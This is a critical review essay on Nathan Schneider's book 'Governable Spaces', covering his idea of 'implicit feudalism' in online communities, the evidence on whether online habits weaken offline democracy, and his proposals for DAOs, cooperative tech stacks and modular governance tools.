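# Nathan Schneider's "Governable Spaces": democratic self-government in online communities

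## The book and its diagnosis: communities whose rulers cannot be removed

*Governable Spaces: Democratic Design for Online Life* (2024) is a book about who holds power in online communities. Its author, Nathan Schneider, is a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder who came to the field from religious studies and journalism. His earlier books cover a protest movement and cooperative business. At Boulder he leads the Media Economies Design Lab (MEDLab), which does research and builds software prototypes. He also chairs the board of Metagov, a research network for people who study and build tools for self-government online.

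University of California Press published the book on 27 February 2024, after peer review. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, provided they share adaptations on the same terms. The university's libraries paid for the open access through TOME, a joint scheme of American universities, university presses and research libraries. In *The Study of Negative Space*, the commentary for his PhD by published work, Schneider (2025) explains that each chapter began as a peer-reviewed paper, which he then rewrote heavily. The book's acknowledgements also list a blog post and a podcast as sources for the third chapter. The book's influence is hard to judge from citations so far. The University of Colorado's record of the book lists six citations, while the figure of over 1,600 that Schneider takes from Google Scholar covers all his work.

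In the introduction and first chapter, Schneider argues that people who start an online community hold power that its members have no built-in way to take back, and that this results from design choices that could have been different. He then argues that running communities this way harms national politics, and proposes software and laws to change it.

Schneider keeps his basic terms loose on purpose. Governance is "the intersection of power and cooperation". Democracy has no fixed definition and is "always a horizon", a longing for power that participants share equitably. A punk band would not put up with the hierarchy of an orchestra, yet the players in both may see themselves as living towards democracy. Self-governance is the practice that moves a group in that direction, and a governable space is a place, online or off, where the practice can happen. This looseness limits his argument.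 He declines to claim that democratic communities perform better than others, and defers the question until communities can set their own goals to measure against. His diagnosis therefore rests on the narrower claim that members cannot change who governs them, rather than on administrators governing badly.

### The garden club and the group chat

Schneider's mother belongs to a neighbourhood garden club, whose members elected her president. The club's bylaws take up eight pages of a 38-page handbook that also has chapters on hospitality and flower arranging. Nobody in the club talks in the "shall" statements of the bylaws, but members can use them to settle disputes and make decisions. The club has relied on these rules since the 1960s.

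Schneider was meanwhile running an email discussion group of five hundred people and wanted to govern it in a similar way. The software had no features for holding elections or settling disputes, and no template for bylaws. He could improvise a vote or summon a jury of members, but no rule defined what counted as a decision. He could also ignore any outcome he disliked, because only he and his fellow administrators had accounts that could carry it out.

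Part of this contrast is legal, since the club is a nonprofit organisation with bylaws that bind its officers, while most email lists are not legal entities. The book opens with an informal gathering, which might make a fairer comparison. A couple of dozen people are having a picnic when it starts to rain. They go home and argue in a group chat about whether to go back. When one of them complains crudely, the person who started the chat removes them from it. The picnic had no bylaws either, but nobody there could remove another guest by pressing a button.

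### What implicit feudalism is

Schneider calls this pattern "implicit feudalism." The design of the platform gives a community's founder or administrators absolute power, and ordinary members have no built-in way to change this. Founders appoint their successors. Decisions are opaque, administrators can silence members as a basic privilege of their position, and members can appeal only to the company that owns the platform. The feudalism is implicit because it comes from which controls platforms provide and which they omit. Platforms rarely profess it, and many profess the opposite.

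Schneider uses "feudalism" as a metaphor. Medieval feudalism was a system of land tenure with lords and vassals, and he takes from it only the picture of many small domains side by side, each under a ruler whom the people inside cannot remove. His claim is also different from "technofeudalism", which usually refers to the economic power of large technology firms. He sets inequality of wealth aside at this stage, so the unpaid moderator of a knitting forum counts as a feudal lord in his sense. Nika Mahnic's review of *Governable Spaces* found the book's use of "feudalism" underdeveloped. That is a fair criticism of its treatment of history, though very little in the argument depends on that history.

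Implicit feudalism can arise without anyone intending it. Schneider calls it "a creature of habit more than of malice", which distinguishes it from a dark pattern, the designers' term for an interface that tricks people, for example by slipping a monthly subscription into what looks like a single donation. Rachel Wood (2025) put the two together in her review of *Governable Spaces* for the Design Research Society, and Schneider invites the confusion by heading a section "A Dark Pattern".

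### Leaving, complaining and deciding

To define what members lack, Schneider builds on the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who in 1970 divided the responses of dissatisfied customers and members into exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is trying to change the organisation from inside. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, divided voice into two kinds. Affective voice, such as debate, expresses feeling or applies pressure but binds nobody. Effective voice, such as a vote, is speech that "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes".

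An upvote may push a post up the feed, but it is not effective voice, because users cannot see how the algorithm weighs it and moderators do not have to respect the result. If a demand that a moderator resign gets ten thousand upvotes, nobody has to act on it. A vote with only twelve participants would be effective voice if a published rule required a moderator who lost it to give up the role.

Affective voice can still be very strong. In 2015 Reddit's moderators protested against the company by making their forums private en masse, which blacked out much of the site, and the interim chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned. But no process had obliged the company to give way, and it then enforced its site-wide rules more strictly. Schneider also describes a smaller case from his own circle. A man he calls Miguel had angered much of his community, and a letter circulated calling for "disassociation",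 with no stated length and no route back. Members could denounce Miguel but had no way to vote him out. He was an administrator of the spaces where everyone met, and he removed his critics from them. Some others chose to leave and lost a community that had mattered to them.

Facebook once offered something close to effective voice. In 2009 it held a vote on changes to its terms, with the result binding on the company if 30 percent of active users took part. About 600,000 did, while Frey and Schneider put the threshold at 60 million. The book's figure of over a billion users at the time is inconsistent with that threshold, because 60 million is 30 percent of 200 million. Schneider treats the episode as "democracy theatre". A sceptic would conclude that people do not want to govern a website. Frey and Schneider's earlier paper leaves more room for this reading, listing laziness, ignorance of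 the vote, low stakes and dislike of both options as possible reasons for the low turnout.

Perhaps communities don't need a formal way to remove a bad administrator, because members can easily leave. Two recent studies give this idea some support. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) found that none of the communities it covered gave members a binding say, but many leaders consulted members anyway, and some feared that influential people would take their expertise elsewhere. *Trust and Friction* (2025) looked at decentralised social media, where communities live on separate servers with their own administrators. The administrators held executive power, but some communities avoided "de facto feudalism" without any formal structure. In one, the members knew enough about technology to call out privacy problems quickly. In another, the administrator was hosting personal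 friends and had a reputation to keep.

Schneider acknowledges this. He notes that administrators often feel pressure to respect members' values, and compares them to hereditary chiefs who consult a council. But he argues that leaving is harder than it appears, since it can mean giving up friends, work contacts or access to one's own culture. The two studies seem consistent with his account of formal power, but they seem to show that leaders are more responsive in daily life than he suggests. This responsiveness is uneven, because a leader who is afraid of losing the resident expert has no such reason to listen to a newcomer.

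### From the sysop's house to the platform

The book argues from history that all this was a choice. From the late 1970s, hobbyists ran bulletin board systems that others reached by telephone, usually on one computer in somebody's home. The owner, or "sysop" (system operator), could unplug it at any time. One sysop recalled lying in bed and working out from the machine's noises what users were doing. It was natural in that setting to treat users as guests. Guides also warned sysops that they might be legally responsible for what users posted, and it became normal to check users' identities by phone or mail. The first specification for such software described the operator as a maintenance worker who could delete messages when users were careless. Later versions added fine-grained powers to censor and punish.

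Other early systems gave similar power to the people who ran them. On Unix-style operating systems, every permission derives from a single "root" user, normally the owner or the owner's employee. Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began in 1980, ran on many servers at universities and companies. Users could vote on which groups to create, but some system administrators refused to carry groups that had won. According to documentation from Usenet's governing board, nobody can force a group's moderators to obey the group's charter.

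LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world, is an example of an owner taking power back. Its users met in the rooms of a virtual house, which ran on a machine at Xerox PARC, a corporate research centre. After crises of bad behaviour, including a notorious sexual assault carried out in text, the administrators, known as wizards, let users make and enforce rules by petition. In 1996 the wizards announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat", a veto over the users' decisions, arguing that somebody would always be legally responsible for the hardware. Schneider treats this as a formative moment, in which self-government extends only as far as the server's owner will tolerate. In an endnote, however, he says that Amy Bruckman, who knew LambdaMOO from her time at PARC, told him the wizards rarely used their fiat, and then mostly because users had asked for features that the maintainers could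 not build.

Large platforms removed most of the old justification for founders' control. Facebook Groups, introduced in 2005, and subreddits, Reddit's user-run forums, take up no space on their founders' computers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what their users do. Platforms could have built elections into their groups, but whoever starts a group still keeps control of it.

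Schneider's explanation is that platforms now reward moderators with "the perk of unchecked power". In the early 1990s America Online appointed "community leaders" to moderate its chat rooms in exchange for cheaper access. Some of them came to see this as underpaid work and protested, and the Department of Labor took an interest. Platforms have since avoided partial payments of that kind.

This is the weakest step in Schneider's argument. The AOL episode explains why companies stopped paying moderators in discounts, but it does not show that they handed out unchecked power as a substitute, or that moderators would quit without it. The survey of Reddit users that Schneider cites in a note found that top-down rule gives moderators some psychological benefits, particularly in large communities, and that more democratic rule gives them others. Inertia would also explain the same history, and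 Schneider himself appeals to it when he writes of habit and of "technical debt", the leftovers of old designs that nobody has replaced. His conclusion holds under either explanation, because a pattern that persists through habit or because it suits a business model is not technically necessary.

Another defence of founder rule is that it spread because it works. Schneider replies with a study of player-run Minecraft servers, in which the median server lasted eight weeks and more than half of the administrators never recruited a committed member. This shows that founder rule doesn't guarantee success, but he gives no comparable figures for elected rule, so we can't tell which works better.

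His clearest example is Git, a program Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 to track changes to the code of Linux, the operating system project he founded. In Git, no copy of a project is the official one. Every developer has a full copy and is, in effect, an administrator. GitHub, the commercial service through which most people now use Git, adds the feudal element by giving each project an owner. The project's creator holds that role until they hand it to someone else. Other people can comment, propose changes, or copy the project and start a rival.

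But the Linux developers had Git without GitHub, and they still did not get democracy. Somebody had to decide which version to release, and that was Torvalds, the project's "benevolent dictator for life". Schneider describes this as a power vacuum. He cites a 1970s essay on "the tyranny of structurelessness", in which the feminist writer Jo Freeman argued that groups without formal structure end up with informal hierarchies that are harder to challenge. So a community that takes the administrator out of its software also needs some procedure to put in the administrator's place.

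### Communities that governed themselves anyway

Some communities found a way to remove their rulers. OneNet, a network of bulletin boards, had a constitution and a board, and its founder, Scott Converse, told Schneider that the members voted him out. This happened in the period when home hardware supposedly made the owner's rule necessary, which suggests that even then ownership made feudalism convenient but not necessary.

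Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux-based operating system, has a constitution under which its developers elect a project leader. It vets newcomers at length before they can vote. Wikipedia editors elect their administrators. The site's founder, Jimmy Wales, keeps a special role for cases where other procedures fail, but his powers have shrunk after he overreached several times. In the late 1990s, the technology news site Slashdot let users earn "karma" from one another, and those with enough of it could moderate comments and judge other people's moderation. This spread moderation among many users but gave them no vote on who owned or ran the site.

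Schneider responds that members of these communities had to work deliberately for years to overcome the design of their tools, whereas the software sets up feudalism by default. This is plausible, and it fits what happened with the programming language Python. When Guido van Rossum, its benevolent dictator of almost thirty years, abruptly resigned in 2018, the developers considered options ranging from a new dictator to no structure at all, and settled on an elected council of five. They could do so because they already had a trusted procedure for proposing changes to the language, and they used it to change their government. Still, Schneider says more than once that apparent exceptions "prove the rule", and if both dictatorships and democracies count as evidence for his thesis, it needs some independent test.

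The nearest thing to one in the chapter is a study of wikis. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, took 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a for-profit host, and analysed every edit from 2004 to April 2010. They wanted to know whether power concentrated as a wiki grew, and on all three of their measures it did:

- With each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, the odds that a wiki would add a new administrator fell to 0.81 times what they had been.
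- A 1 percent rise in accounts went with a 3 percent rise in administrators' own activity in the wiki's administrative pages, holding the total activity there constant.
- The same 1 percent rise went with a 5 percent increase in the number of experienced editors' contributions that administrators reverted.

On average, a small group that was there from the start kept the offices and used them against experienced colleagues. Schneider finds this unsurprising, since the wikis ran on MediaWiki, software that gives all privileges to the administrator who installs it. Wikipedia also runs on MediaWiki, yet it holds elections, which Schneider attributes to long-cultivated norms and a complex system of roles. Frey and Schneider had already written that users' norms do more than the platform's design to keep Wikipedia's administrators accountable.

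The study cannot isolate the software's effect. All 683 wikis had the same software and the same host, so neither can explain why, as Shaw and Hill remark, some looked more robustly democratic than others. Their size did vary. Comparing them with Wikipedia does not isolate the software either, because Wikipedia belongs to a nonprofit foundation, and Schneider observes that communities tend to mirror the ownership of their platform. The safest reading is that MediaWiki's defaults permit oligarchy and do nothing to prevent it, but a determined community can build something else on top. This is a weaker claim than the chapter sometimes makes, but it is enough to support the argument that defaults matter, because few communities are that determined.

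### Two objections

Shaw and Hill interpret their results as support for the "iron law of oligarchy", which the sociologist Robert Michels proposed in 1911. It holds that as membership organisations grow large and complex, a small group of leaders comes to monopolise authority and pursue its own interests. If Michels was right, better software would change little, and a few committed members might run the garden club regardless of its bylaws.

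Schneider answers that the oligarchies researchers find online "begin to seem preordained" once one looks at what the tools allow, and that the drift toward oligarchy might not be such an iron law if software didn't nudge people that way. This is a sound caution about the online evidence, since nobody can learn whether groups would remove their leaders by studying groups that can't. But it doesn't adequately answer Michels, who was writing about political parties decades before software existed, and Schneider concedes that the formal procedures of offline organisations can mask oligarchy too. A better argument would be that elections, though never a guarantee against entrenched leaders, let members remove a leader without leaving the group, which most online communities don't allow.

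Media scholars have long criticized arguments like Schneider's for treating a device as the cause of social outcomes and overlooking how people shape their own institutions. This error is called technological determinism, and Schneider admits to "edging around that theoretical sinkhole". He holds that tools constrain politics. He agrees with the political theorist Langdon Winner that artifacts have politics, and he blames the tools, and the economies that reinforce them, more than the people who use them. He thinks his position avoids determinism because people who practise self-government can remake their tools, and the new tools then make further self-government easier. He adds that technical fixes alone will not work, since money and corporate power decide which designs get built.

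The reply does clear Schneider of the charge, because a constraint that people can rebuild doesn't fix the outcome. But if communities need practice in self-government before they can build better tools, and need better tools before they can get that practice, it is hard to see where most of them would begin. Python's developers began with a habit of deciding things together, which they had formed for another purpose while the project's dictator was still in office.

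## Whether online habits weaken democracy offline

The habit that Python's developers carried over was a useful one. The most ambitious claim in *Governable Spaces* is that bad habits travel too, from online groups into national politics. Schneider adds "one more accusation to the pile" of charges against social media, which is that its design has contributed to "the atrophy of everyday democratic skills". The argument has four steps:

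1. People learn to govern themselves by doing it in ordinary groups, such as clubs and unions.
2. Much of this group life has moved online.
3. Online groups rarely give their members a binding say.
4. People therefore lose democratic skills and put up with autocrats more readily.

The book's first chapter bases its case on whether members have a binding say in how their groups are run. Schneider mostly treats the move online as obvious, but it could mean either that existing groups added online tools or that online groups displaced them. A garden club that starts a group chat keeps its bylaws and elections, so its members lose no practice in governing themselves. Schneider's argument needs online groups to have replaced self-governing ones, or to have taken the time people would have given them, and he offers no figures for either. In 2000, before social media was widespread, the political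 scientist Robert Putnam argued that American clubs had already been losing members for decades.

### Associations as schools

The idea that clubs train citizens comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and was struck by how readily Americans formed associations. He argued that people who handle many small affairs together get better at handling large ones. People without that experience fear what they might lose while learning, so they avoid forming associations at all. This matters to Schneider because people who avoid associations don't gain the experience, so the decline reinforces itself.

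Tocqueville's best-known phrase on the subject, "large free schools", fits the argument less well because it described political associations, where people went to learn how to associate in general. He thought that clubs helped political association, which greatly strengthened clubs in return. So some of the influence runs from politics to clubs, and we would expect groups to be weaker where political life decays, whatever software they use.

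Schneider disagrees with Tocqueville's support for spreading democracy by colonial conquest. He prefers a line of thinkers that begins with C. L. R. James, the Trinidadian historian of Haiti's revolution. In "Every Cook Can Govern", a mid-1950s essay, James imagined labour unions reviving Greek democracy by choosing officeholders at random. His collaborator Grace Lee Boggs, a philosopher, organised among factory workers in Detroit and taught generations of activists to trust people to find their own answers. The writer adrienne maree brown, who learned from Boggs, compares societies to fractals, shapes whose large patterns repeat their small ones. She thinks Americans "don't know how to do democracy" and will not govern a country justly until they can practise their solutions locally.

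James's claim that every cook can govern is in tension with the idea of atrophy. If he is right, people don't need years of schooling before they can govern, and a decade of Facebook groups should not have taken away their ability. Schneider recalls attending a public high school where students helped set the rules in weekly town meetings, and where he led the design of an admissions policy with no formal preparation. The experience convinced him that people will govern capably if they get a real chance and some guidance. The two ideas can both hold if people lose confidence, or stop expecting to be asked, but keep the underlying ability. That would be a milder loss than "atrophy" suggests, and easier to reverse.

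### What happens when people practise

Most of the empirical support comes from work cited in two endnotes. One lists work that finds democratic government and lively civic associations in the same places, which Schneider accurately describes as a correlation. The other lists studies of "spillover effects", in which people who take part in local decisions become more likely to get involved in government. He describes these effects as causal.

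The strongest evidence in that list is a pair of workplace experiments. Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, randomly assigned 65 sewing groups in a Chinese textile factory, with 1,752 workers, to one of two kinds of morning meeting. In the usual meetings, the supervisor lectured for twenty minutes and wrote up a production goal for each worker. In the participatory meetings, held once a week for six weeks, the supervisor kept quiet while the workers discussed their problems and announced their own goals. Four weeks after the last meeting, workers in the participatory groups scored 3.87 on a six-point scale of deference to authority, against 4.23 for the others. They also reported more interest in politics. A second experiment, with 172 administrative staff at an American university, found a similar-sized effect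 on deference but with much wider margins of error.

So a small change in how a group runs can alter what its members think about authority in general, at least for some weeks and on a questionnaire. But the workers could not vote on how the factory ran or remove the supervisor. They could speak, and their boss had to listen. In Schneider's terms, this is much closer to affective voice than to effective voice, and he thinks online life already has plenty of affective voice. If twenty minutes of talk a week makes people less deferential, years of complaining on Reddit might do the same. Schneider could reply that the silent supervisor made the difference, since people who complain online rarely have someone in charge who must listen.

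Votes did count in New York City's participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. In *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, Johnson, Carlson and Reynolds (2023) linked participants to state voting records and compared them with similar voters in districts without the scheme. Taking part was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points in the probability of voting in ordinary elections, and a larger increase among people who often vote less, such as the young and the poor. But participants weren't chosen at random, so they may have been keener on politics than people who look identical in the records. In the same endnote, Schneider cites *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, in which van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies of small citizens' panels and judged the evidence for most spillover effects tentative. Schneider does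 not mention that caution in the text.

A larger experiment appeared after the book. In *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (2024), Wu, Mai and colleagues randomly chose which communities in a Chinese megacity would let residents deliberate and vote on the local budget. Six months after the start, they surveyed 7,851 residents in 39 communities. Residents of the chosen communities were 7 percentage points more likely to report voting in neighbourhood committee elections and 12 points more likely to report volunteering. They were no more likely to petition the government, and the gains were generally larger for activities that a separate sample of Chinese people rated as less risky.

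They wanted more improvement from the central government (1.80 against 1.61 on a four-point scale), but they were also slightly more satisfied with the country's policies. This doesn't fit well with the last step of Schneider's argument, which assumes that practice in self-government makes people less willing to put up with autocrats, because here it made them more active and somewhat more contented citizens of an autocracy.

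Researchers who follow the same people over several years have mostly found smaller effects. In *Schools or Pools of Democracy?*, van Ingen and van der Meer (2015) used four waves of a representative Dutch panel to study what happened when people joined or left voluntary associations, the closest match to Schneider's garden club. People who became active showed little or no increase in political discussion, interest, action or sense of political influence. Politically engaged people were more likely to join and less likely to leave, which by itself would make members look more political than non-members. They also looked for decline among people who quit, which is the closest this literature comes to testing for atrophy. Overall, they found little support for the idea that associations play a major part in shaping their members' politics.

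Research on workplaces shows a similar pattern. A survey of more than 14,000 workers in 27 European countries, reported by the University of Illinois News Bureau, linked having a say at work to political participation. But Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, found no such effect in a Swedish panel, and argued that earlier studies may have overestimated it because they surveyed people only once. *Does Work Experience Change Your Political Attitudes?* also uses panel data, and finds that differences in attitude between people in different kinds of job are mostly not caused by the work.

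These results can all be true, because the experiments gave people an unusual amount of say, while most choir members never chair a meeting or vote on anything contentious. Practice in making decisions may teach people something that membership alone doesn't. If so, the size of the loss depends on how many people used to make the decisions, and in many clubs that was probably a handful. None of these researchers compared online groups that elect their moderators with groups that don't, which is the comparison most needed to test Schneider's argument.

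### Homesteads and homeplaces

In the second chapter of *Governable Spaces*, Schneider asks why people who built online communities this way thought they were spreading democracy. He starts from "The Californian Ideology", a mid-1990s essay in which Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a faith that more information and connection, fuelled by capitalism, would produce a flourishing democracy and end the quarrel between left and right. Schneider calls this "the politics of no-politics", because its believers expected technology to replace political action. Barbrook and Cameron were writing about political economy, and Schneider applies their diagnosis to the everyday experience of belonging to an online group.

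At this scale, Schneider calls the ideology homesteading. The Homestead Act of 1862 invited settlers to claim plots of land in the American West, where Native peoples already lived. The male settler ruled his household, and that private rule gave him his standing as a democratic citizen in town. Schneider sees the same combination online, where whoever claims a space rules it, and the arrangement passes for democratic because anyone who dislikes it can leave and claim another. The metaphor comes from the internet's early users. Howard Rheingold subtitled his 1993 book about the WELL, an early online community, *Homesteading on the Electronic Frontier*.

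The WELL's design goals included the sentence "It would be self-governing", which ended in an ellipsis. Rheingold later described its early government as a benevolent dictatorship, and users had no say when a new owner bought it in 1994. Commercial pressure also favoured top-down control. Venture capitalists look for companies that can grow without limit, and politics is slow, whereas the network keeps growing if unhappy members leave and start another group.

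Schneider contrasts the homestead with the "homeplace", a term from the writer bell hooks. She used it for homes, made by Black women in a racist society, where Black people could strive to be "subjects, not objects". There, people who could not leave that society found some freedom together. Schneider thinks online spaces can be homeplaces too, especially for marginalised groups, and cites a private Instagram thread that brown started in 2016. She invited friends to post daily portraits of themselves for a month and affirm one another's beauty. Six people responded, and the thread was still very active a year later.

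The example complicates Schneider's argument, because Instagram gave brown's friends no constitution and they don't seem to have missed having one. If such a thread builds the trust and skill that democracy needs, people can acquire both under feudal software, and having a binding say matters less than the first chapter suggests. Schneider partly concedes this when he writes that "the feudal power flows are never the whole story."

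### From the group chat to the strongman

Much of the evidence that homesteading fed an authoritarian revival consists of resemblances. When Egyptians rose up in 2011, the world's press named Wael Ghonim as their leader because he had created an important Facebook page, though he lived abroad and insisted that the movement had no leader. The QAnon conspiracy movement followed a pseudonymous prophet, and a documentary maker concluded that the prophet was the administrator of the website where the prophecies appeared. Curtis Yarvin, a blogger and technology entrepreneur, wants the state to be structured like a startup and openly favours monarchy.

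The Egyptian case does show outsiders mistaking control of an account for leadership of a movement. The QAnon and Yarvin examples are weaker evidence. Schneider offers no evidence that QAnon's followers learned deference from the moderators of their online groups, and Yarvin's model is the company, which had bosses long before the internet. The chapter also opens by observing that democracy has long coexisted with undemocratic workplaces and patriarchal families, and in Athens with slavery. This weakens its argument, because if citizens could work under a boss and still run a republic, it isn't clear why a forum moderator should do more damage.

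Schneider cites figures from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, showing that the share of people living in autocracies rose from 49 percent in 2011 to 70 percent in 2021. Because the share is of people, not countries, a few populous countries can drive it. India, which he names among the democracies that have elected leaders with autocratic tendencies, has more than a sixth of the world's population, so reclassifying it alone can move the total by about 17 points.

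Social networks spread at around the same time, and Schneider notes that they seem to have roughly preceded the new strongmen. His theory predicts that order, but so do many others, and the networks also reached countries where democracy held up. In a 2026 podcast interview, Plutopia News Network's *Nathan Schneider*, he said that the problem began with the earliest online spaces, before big technology companies made much money from them. He said that civic associations now have people practising "a kind of choice among which Lord we will go to serve". The early start makes the timing weaker evidence for his theory, because if the design dates from the first bulletin boards, it cannot by itself explain a decline in the 2010s. The number of people online by then, or some other new cause, must also have contributed.

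Schneider lists several other possible causes of democratic decline, including inequality, corruption, climate-driven migration and elites with too little civic spirit. The role of elites most threatens his argument. His notes cite Larry Bartels's book *Democracy Erodes from the Top*. If democracy does erode that way, leaders may dismantle institutions whether or not voters have lost any democratic skills.

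Polarising feeds pose a different difficulty for Schneider's explanation, because they could also be how social media harms democracy. An algorithm that promotes abusive posts would still promote them if every group on the platform elected its moderators. So evidence that social media harms democracy doesn't by itself support his explanation. Schneider also observes that TikTok has shifted attention from communities to individuals watching what the platform serves them. Those viewers have no feudal lord in his sense, because they have no group.

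Weak democracy offline could also shape online habits. People who have lost faith in elections may not think to ask for them in a group chat, and companies have little reason to build features nobody requests. Schneider comes close to saying this when he writes that daily life in countries with "calcified" democracies also makes autocracy seem inevitable. It would fit his theory if online habits and offline politics each weakened democracy in the other, but the size of the online contribution would still be unknown.

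Schneider writes in the introduction that much of what he argues for is "untested supposition", since nobody has yet built the stage on which to rehearse online self-government. That remark applies most directly to his proposals, but he makes a similar admission in the second chapter about the link between small and large politics. There he relies on brown and on Philip Agre, an engineer turned humanities professor who argued that political skills people practise at small scales extend to larger ones. Schneider concedes that neither gives "a comprehensive account of the causality". He concludes in the same chapter that online practices "at least partly" tell the story of the wider shift, but in the epilogue he writes without qualification that social networks have "fed democratic erosion".

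### The Reddit strike

The Reddit blackout of July 2015, which the researcher J. Nathan Matias studied as a case of collective action, is hard to reconcile with the idea that feudal software weakens political skill. Reddit's moderators had worked within such software for years and still managed to act together. The protests of 2011 also count against this idea, since activists who had organised on social media then taught consensus procedures to crowds of strangers in public squares.

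Schneider's answer to the 2011 protests is that online tools helped people mobilise but hardly any of their gains lasted. Reddit's moderators won no lasting say from their strike either. He also describes the strike as a revolt of lords against a monarch. The software let moderators close their forums without consulting their members. On this reading, the strike shows that people who hold power learn to use it, but it is little evidence of what everyone else was learning.

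Research on offline work lends this some support. *Empowered for democracy* (2026) reports, from British and other European data, that employees who supervise others feel more empowered and are more involved in politics than those who don't, especially in countries where workers have little say. Moderators may be in a similar position. But Reddit has many moderators, including some who would never have led an offline group such as a garden club. Nobody has counted whether more people have lost practice in democracy because of platforms like Reddit than have gained it there.

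## What Schneider proposes, and what reviewers doubt

The case for Schneider's remedies doesn't depend on their effect on national politics, since members may want a way to remove a bad moderator regardless. In the second half of *Governable Spaces*, he looks at communities that have tried other ways of governing, the software they would need, and the laws and money that would let these approaches spread. He treats a governable space as a direction to move in and sets no minimum standard for one, so his proposals are easy to start on but hard to test.

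### Justice circles and blockchains

The third chapter pairs transformative justice activists, who want to deal with harm without calling the police, with developers around Ethereum, who want to run organisations through code. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner controls it. The two groups rarely speak to each other, but Schneider chose them because both try to keep order without relying on state violence.

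In one of Schneider's examples, a case of partner abuse, a court would charge someone and seek a punishment, whereas a transformative justice process would begin by asking each partner what happened. They might then meet in a circle with a facilitator and friends, where the person who caused the harm takes responsibility and apologises. If an unjust eviction had made things worse, the group might also campaign against the landlord. Mariame Kaba, a Chicago activist who has taught transformative justice for years, tells people not to use her workbook unless they plan to meet the participants in person.

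That warning is awkward for a book about online life. Schneider, working with the media scholar Amy Hasinoff, replies that the trouble lies in how platforms grow. Companies rely on global rulebooks and automated enforcement to keep adding users cheaply. Schneider and Hasinoff propose subsidiarity, which means keeping decisions as local as possible within a larger system. Mastodon, a social network that runs on many separately governed servers, already works partly this way. Its communities have acted together against Gab, a platform friendly to white supremacists, without a central company telling them to.

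Local control can also protect abusers. Schneider cites a documentary about Hollow Water, an Ojibway village in Canada where sexual abuse had become endemic. The village's accountability process needed pressure from other First Nations communities and from the Canadian legal system. The case is a good argument for subsidiarity, but it counts against the idea that such processes can do without the state.

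Ethereum, a blockchain, gives communities a way to make decisions binding. On an ordinary platform, the server's owner can overrule a vote, as LambdaMOO's wizards did. Ethereum lets members instead put their money and voting rules into a program that no single person controls, called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. In MolochDAO, for example, a grant fund that began in 2019, members pool digital money, vote on which projects to support, and can withdraw their stake if they are unhappy.

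DAOs have also tried voting systems that are rare elsewhere. Quadratic funding, for example, divides a pool of matching money among projects according to the size of donations and the number of donors. The standard formula takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots together and squares the total. A hundred people who give $1 each therefore count for a hundred times as much as one person who gives $100. But that one person could open a hundred accounts and give $1 from each. Blockchains have no built-in way to identify individual people, so this is hard to prevent.

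Most decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) allocate votes by tokens held, and because people can buy tokens, Schneider concedes that the rich often end up in charge. He wants DAOs to borrow from cooperatives, which give each member an equal vote, and to write basic rights into their code.

The two groups also have very different resources. Crypto developers had millions of dollars from speculation to fund their experiments, while the activists often work in poor and heavily policed neighbourhoods. Mahnic credits Schneider with acknowledging this, but objects that relying on venture capital only moves control from one kind of property owner to another. The objection doesn't apply to justice circles, which have nothing for an investor to own, but it is strong against DAOs, since Schneider himself reports that venture capitalists hold large stakes in important ones and can dominate their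 votes.

### Governable stacks

To programmers, a stack is a set of hardware and software in which each layer depends on the ones below. Schneider extends the term to people and raw materials. A community's customs depend on its apps, the apps on servers, cables and corporate owners, and all of these on electricity and mines. In a governable stack, the community has chosen and arranged the layers so that it can govern them. For each layer, Schneider asks who is ultimately in control, how participants can share that power, and whether the layer helps people resist exploitation.

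His main example is May First Movement Technology, a cooperative that provides web hosting and cloud services to about 850 members, mostly activist organisations in the United States and Mexico. It uses only open-source software. Schneider has taken part for a decade. He has moved much of his daily computing onto its servers and takes part in its decisions through bilingual conference calls and online ballots.

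May First shows that a governable stack can work for organisations already committed to the idea, but Schneider's other examples suggest that it is much harder for everyone else. His lab at Boulder runs its own software for chat, file sharing and polls, and students can learn to administer it. Most have had little part in its decisions, and the software's glitches often remind them why they prefer commercial services. Social.coop, a Mastodon server that he helped found in 2017, was meant to run as a cooperative, but Mastodon had no tools for that. The founders therefore added Loomio for decisions, a wiki for bylaws, Open Collective for money and Matrix for chat, and members ended up with far too many accounts.

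Schneider presents governable stacks as resistance to "digital colonialism", his umbrella term for the ways governments and companies dominate people by controlling internet technology. One of his examples is humanitarian organisations that collect data about refugees, don't let the refugees see it, and use it to raise funds. His model of resistance is Gandhi's spinning wheel. By making their own cloth, Indians would depend less on English mills and practise ruling themselves before independence.

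Schneider says in the book that harvesting data is not the same as seizing land or committing genocide. In his later PhD commentary, he warns again about stretching the word "colonialism" too far, though he still sees structural similarities between colonialism and data harvesting. Mahnic finds his treatment of colonialism and democracy underdeveloped and wants an account of how they relate to neoliberal capitalism. This weakness matters more than the vagueness of "feudalism" did, because here the comparison has to support a strategy. Homespun cloth threatened a trade from which Britain profited, and people across India could take it up, but losing May First's 850 members would hardly affect the largest platforms. Schneider replies that spinning wheels were small too, and that people who have used one governable tool stop believing that ungovernable ones are inevitable.

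### Modular politics

Social.coop's founders had to piece their government together by hand. Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Politics*, proposed a system that would make this routine. They gave it four design goals:

- Modularity: members and platform operators can build a system from parts that fit together.
- Expressiveness: the parts can carry out as wide a range of procedures as possible.
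- Portability: people can take a tool made for one platform and use it on another.
- Interoperability: systems on different platforms can share data and influence each other's decisions.

The goals draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation. She found that successful institutions are usually nested inside one another and vary enormously. The goals conflict somewhat, because parts fit together only if they follow a standard, and any standard makes some procedures harder to build. Schneider and colleagues accept that they may have to give up some expressiveness.

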